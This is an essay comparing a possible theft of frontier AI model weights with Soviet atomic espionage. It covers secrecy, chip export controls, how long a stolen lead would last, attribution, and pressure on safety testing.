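Aschenbrenner's historical argument for secrecy goes back to 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor. Leo Szilard and others persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish the result. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published figure to check against, and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner writes that this mistake doomed the German project. It certainly hurt the project, but German leaders also decided in 1942 against an all-out bomb program, so using graphite might not have saved it. Fermi also had only one result to keep secret, whereas Aschenbrenner says that thousands of people at AI companies know important secrets.

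Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Whether they did is hard to check, because an employee can leak a method from memory. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they protected their methods, but Chinese models have trailed by only months. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could distillation, published research or good Chinese engineers.

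In *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) also begin with Los Alamos, and argue that protecting weights from foreign governments would take "a level of security never seen before". The history supports them, since Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked inside Los Alamos.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) opposes spying for a different reason. It draws on a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing teams can go faster by neglecting safety. The risk is greatest when the teams are hostile, know about each other's progress and are nearly level. Spying tends to increase all three conditions, so the study recommends opposing it whichever side one favors. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a team that is far behind may take extreme risks because it has no other chance of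 winning, so a theft that narrows the gap could make it more careful. The espionage study concludes that the added hostility would probably outweigh this benefit.

The study also warns that secrecy, the obvious defense against spies, could make it harder for researchers to understand AI systems and to notice when one has dangerous aims. It quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who wrote in 2021 that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that they may not stop a technology from spreading. The history of restricted data supports both points. Congress created this legal category in 1946 and it is still in force 80 years later, yet the Soviet Union had a bomb within three years. One reader of the study added that a country that knows nothing about its rivals' progress cannot tell whether it is ahead, so it has to assume it may be behind.

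*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He concludes that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful AI, because secrecy will not delay rivals long enough to finish it then.

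Other writers think the comparison is misleading. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) points out that AI has uses throughout the economy and needs no ingredient that governments can withhold as easily as plutonium or enriched uranium. It adds that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* objects that tens of firms in many countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit.

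These critics mainly oppose proposals to control AI the way treaties and inspectors control nuclear material. Their objections are weaker against a comparison of two thefts. Many firms build AI models, but only a few have the weights that a foreign government would most want to steal.

### Instructions and finished products

The Soviets had a detailed plan of the American bomb almost four years before they had made enough plutonium to build one. A thief with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model the same day. Training is the slow and expensive step in AI, as making plutonium was for the bomb, and it produces the weights. In this respect, stolen weights are more like stolen plutonium than a stolen plan, except that the owner still has them and the thief can make as many copies as he likes.

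This difference reverses one of the 2021 study's conclusions. The study predicted that spying would matter less if developers could reach very powerful AI simply by making existing kinds of models larger, because there would be no simple idea like implosion to steal. That is reasonable for the theft of ideas, but the more a model's abilities depend on expensive training, the more a thief saves by stealing the trained weights.

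A thief could also check stolen weights more easily than the Soviets could check stolen bomb designs. Beria feared a trap and set up parallel laboratories to test what the spies had sent. A thief could give a stolen model hard problems and see within hours whether it solves them, though checking that the developer had not hidden something harmful in it would take longer.

Stealing weights teaches a thief less about how to build the next model than copying the American bomb taught Soviet scientists about bomb design. They had to repeat much of the American work, and in doing so they learned enough to design better bombs. The 2021 study adds that researchers' judgment about which problems are worth pursuing is hard to steal because it is hard to write down. A government could bring home people who have this judgment, but the Soviet Union had trouble trusting even its own returning spies, such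 as George Koval, and made limited use of them.

### Chips and uranium

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as Groves's purchasing trust tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. The trust failed because the Soviets found ore in places the Americans had not counted on. Advanced chips, by contrast, have to be manufactured. According to Horowitz and Kahn, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers can move finished chips, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. Horowitz and Kahn also expect that Chinese companies could eventually learn to make comparable chips.

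A shortage of chips is less of an obstacle than a shortage of plutonium, because a country with half the chips it wants can still run half as many copies of a model, while half the plutonium needed for a bomb is not enough to build one. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. But each American company has only part of the American share, so a Chinese government that stole a company's model and pooled the country's chips might come much closer to matching that company's computing power.

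Theft also weakens controls on materials. The 2021 study notes that the uranium trust might have worked far better if spies had not supplied information about the plutonium route, since the Soviets' low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium but poorly suited to enrichment. Similarly, chip controls are meant to make it hard to train a frontier model, but a thief with the weights can skip the training. Girish Sastry and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, say that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

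### How long a stolen lead would last

A simple example shows how quickly a stolen model would lose its value. It rests on four assumptions:

- The thief's own models match the developer's after seven months. This is the average Chinese lag since 2023 according to Epoch AI, whose estimates range from 4 to 14 months.
- The developer finishes a clearly stronger model every six months.
- The thief has one-seventh of the developer's computing power.
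- The thief gets only the weights, takes them on the day the developer finishes the model, and can run them at once.

The six-month interval fits the recent pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of AI abilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in six months, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Month | Developer | Thief |
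|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes model A | Steals model A |
| 6 | Finishes model B | Has only model A |
| 7 | Has model B | Would have matched model A without the theft |
| 13 | Has model C, finished in month 12 | Matches model B through its own work |

The thief matches the developer for six months and gets model A's abilities seven months early. If the theft happens three months after the developer finishes the model, the thief matches the developer for three months and gets the abilities four months early. A larger lead would save the thief more time but would not make the match last longer. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. With that lag, the thief would get the abilities nine months early but would still fall behind when model B appeared.

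Even during those six months, the thief would be equal only in the quality of its best model. With one-seventh of the computing power, it could run about one-seventh as many copies if both sides used their chips in the same way. Having fewer copies would matter a great deal for an economy but much less for a spy agency.

The Joint Committee's staff estimated that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months, more than twice what the AI thief gains here. But the AI thief temporarily closes the whole gap, whereas by the staff's estimate the spies shortened the interval between the first American and Soviet tests by only a little over a quarter.

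The Soviet gain also lasted longer. A bomb of the 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1955, even though American designers had much better ones by then. A stolen model also keeps its abilities, but other people can soon get the same abilities without stealing. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, an open model, found ways to break into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A thief who wanted to attack ordinary software might therefore gain only a few months from stealing a newly released model. An unreleased model, or one with a dangerous ability that no open model has, could be worth more.

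A stolen model may also be out of date by the time the theft becomes public. When the public learned about Fuchs in February 1950, the only bomb the Soviet Union had tested was the one he had helped it copy. If a theft of weights took 22 months to become public, as Linwei Ding's copying at Google did, the developer in the example would have finished three newer models. The thief would have matched the stolen model and two of its successors through its own work. Emergency measures would come too late to make up for the lost model, and their value would depend on whether they prevented the next theft.

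The example assumes that the thief steals once. A thief who still had access to the developer's computers could copy every new model and keep up with the developer indefinitely. Fuchs passed information to the Soviet Union for more than seven years, so a lasting intrusion is at least as good a parallel as a single stolen file. After a theft, finding out whether the thief still had access would be more urgent than working out what the stolen model was worth.

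### What investigators could detect and prove

The United States could identify Joe-1 from its debris within three weeks, without relying on Soviet statements. A government that runs a stolen model on its own chips leaves no comparable evidence for outsiders to collect.

Even an attack with an AI model may not reveal which model the attackers used. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion into Taiwan's government networks in early July. The attackers' tool ran up to eight AI agents over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not identify the model. Investigators sometimes can, as when TeamT5, a Taiwanese company, reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated hackers were using DeepSeek and other open models. But it will often be easier to show that attackers used AI than to show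 that they used a stolen model.

The evidence might therefore come from the developer's records of who copied a file and where it went. The government could publish such records without exposing its own spies, whereas the best evidence against Fuchs and Hall was in the secret decrypts. American officials have also shown that they can expose foreign hackers in some detail. In August 2026, Lee reports, the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to hackers who worked for a Chinese company, and said that the company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group had been active since May 2018, about eight years before this disclosure.

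If American intelligence learned of the theft from inside the thief's networks, officials would face the same problem they had with the decrypted Soviet cables. They would be accusing a foreign government without revealing their best evidence, and that government could deny the charge, as China did after the September advisory on distillation.

Officials who know that a theft occurred but not what came of it tend to assume the worst. In February 1950, General Loper inferred from what Fuchs had known that the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs. People have made similar guesses about AI. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research and code. Both Loper and Andreessen reasoned from what a spy could have taken, and neither offered evidence that a spy had taken it.

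A developer whose weights were stolen would be in a better position than Loper because it would still have the same model. It could test how well the model writes malicious software or plans biological experiments, and so set a fairly firm limit on what the thief gained on the first day. After that it would have to guess, because it would not know how many chips the thief had, how the thief had trained the model further, or whether the thief had also copied its training methods. The tests can also fall behind the models' abilities, as some of Anthropic's have.

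Accurate information would have reassured Washington in 1950, because the Soviets were much weaker than Loper feared. But if a developer had considered the stolen model too dangerous to release, accurate test results could be more frightening than rumors.

### Who would react to the news

News of a weights theft, like Fuchs's arrest, would mainly affect the victim's own politics and alliances. The thief would already have the model, and would learn mainly that someone had noticed the theft, and perhaps how.

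Moscow did react to Truman's announcement of January 31, 1950, but that announcement was about an American program, not a theft. A government that exposed a theft of weights would give the thief little useful information. If it also announced a crash program, though, the thief's government might well speed up its own.

The public accusations of 2026 have so far had modest effects. Stan judged that neither the September advisory nor China's denial changed what either government would do next, because the advisory assigned blame without imposing a penalty. He also noted that European companies and public bodies use the Chinese models named in the advisory, yet no European regulator had commented. The British reaction to Fuchs is a poor guide here, because Britain had employed him and wanted American secrets. Allies would have more at stake if thieves took weights from a data center on their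 territory or through one of their contractors. Congress might then become less willing to share models with them, as it became less willing to share atomic secrets with Britain.

The news would also help people who already had a program to propose, as the Fuchs case helped supporters of the hydrogen bomb. Some AI proposals already exist, including Aschenbrenner's plan for locking down laboratories and a proposal to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government nearly listed the company but held back to avoid inflaming tensions before Trump met Xi. A proven theft of weights would give supporters of both measures a much stronger argument.

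It would not make them certain to win. The White House held back over DeepSeek in June, and it agreed to regular talks with China weeks after the September advisory. But these cases involved lesser offenses than stealing a frontier model. People who want AI development to slow down could also ask why companies were building models they could not protect. The senators who called for disarmament in February 1950 failed, but Truman had chosen the other course by then.

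A revealed theft can also make people underrate a rival. Soviet scientists tested a modern hydrogen bomb of their own design in 1955, though Fuchs's arrest had made it easier to think they had merely copied. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI could lead readers to a similar mistake about DeepSeek. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of copied data. They may be right about the cost, but that would not mean DeepSeek's engineers needed to copy.

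Suspicion would probably fall on foreign-born staff, especially researchers from China if China were the suspected thief. Aschenbrenner's proposals for vetting and constant monitoring would make that suspicion easier to act on. Some concern is justified, because the 2021 study suggests that AI spies are more likely than the atomic ones to act out of nationalism or for money, and that a government could force its citizens abroad to help. But birthplace was a poor guide to the atomic spies. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, and the immigrants Bethe, Fermi and Teller did not spy. Strict vetting could also drive good researchers away from the most careful companies, and they might then work for the rival, as Qian Xuesen did.

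### More speed or less safety

Washington had a lot of room to speed up its nuclear program in 1950, but AI companies are already racing one another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so news of a theft seems unlikely to make spending grow much faster.

The companies could save time by doing less safety work. A developer with a lead can hold back a model for more testing without letting a rival get ahead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

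To judge what a theft would do to this margin, it helps to ask how long the developer could wait. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. In the example above, the thief builds a match for model B in month 13, so the developer could finish B seven months late, in month 13 instead of month 6, before the thief overtook it. If the thief only runs model A, the theft does not shorten this delay.

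The thief could also use model A to speed up its own research, seven months before it could have built an equal model itself. The table shows the result for two rates of improvement.

| Effect of the stolen model on the thief's research | Thief matches model B | Longest safe delay for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 13 | 7 months |
| 20 percent faster | Month 11.6 | 5.6 months |
| Twice as fast | Month 6.5 | Half a month |

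A research speedup of 20 percent would shorten the developer's margin by only 1.4 months. Doubling the speed of research would remove nearly all of it. That is close to the case that worries Aschenbrenner most, the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. A thief with few chips would have trouble getting that large a speedup, because copies of the model working as researchers would compete with their own experiments for computing power. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer think, a pause by American companies would also leave them less to copy and give the developer more time than the table shows.

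People under pressure would probably not make this calculation. A company that had just lost its best model might assume that it had no margin left and cut its testing short. It might also have to accept security rules that slowed its researchers. Aschenbrenner says such rules might slow a company by 10 percent, which he considers worthwhile for the country but not for a company whose competitors do not follow them. He also warns that extreme measures would slow research much more if the government imposed them suddenly than if companies introduced them gradually.

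With less time and more rules, AI companies would be tempted to cut work that didn't make their models stronger or protect them, and safety research would be most at risk. The AEC made a similar choice in March 1950, when it shelved a reactor for generating electricity so that its engineers could work on weapons.

### Which revelation a theft would resemble

The news of the Soviet bomb in 1949 changed more than the news of Fuchs's spying a few months later. It revealed that the American nuclear monopoly had ended and started the hydrogen bomb debate, while the Fuchs case mainly strengthened arguments people were already making.

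If a theft of AI weights became public through an indictment or a leak, it would look more like the Fuchs case than the first Soviet bomb test. There would be an accusation, a culprit or a suspected country, and a question about how security had failed, but no equivalent of the explosion. The news also wouldn't end a perceived American monopoly, since the American public already knows that Chinese companies make strong models.

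Stolen weights would give the thief a working model, just as Joe-1 gave the Soviet Union a working bomb. Once officials had confirmed the theft, they would have to assume that the thief could already use the model. When American officials learned in 1950 how spies had contributed to the Soviet bomb, they already knew from the test that the Soviets had one. With stolen weights, officials might learn of the theft first and never see direct evidence of how the thief had used the model.

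Events could also follow the same order as in 1949 and 1950. A rival might release a surprisingly good model, and investigators might later trace it to a theft. The release would then have most of the effect on the race, as Joe-1 did, and the discovery of the theft would mostly affect how people explained the rival's model and whom they blamed for it.

If the developer had kept the stolen model private, the disclosure of the theft might also reveal to the public how capable it was. Other developers would then learn that such a model was possible, as Soviet physicists learned from the Mike and Bravo tests that a very large hydrogen bomb could work. For a competitor with good researchers and plenty of chips, knowing this could be more useful than knowing who stole the model.
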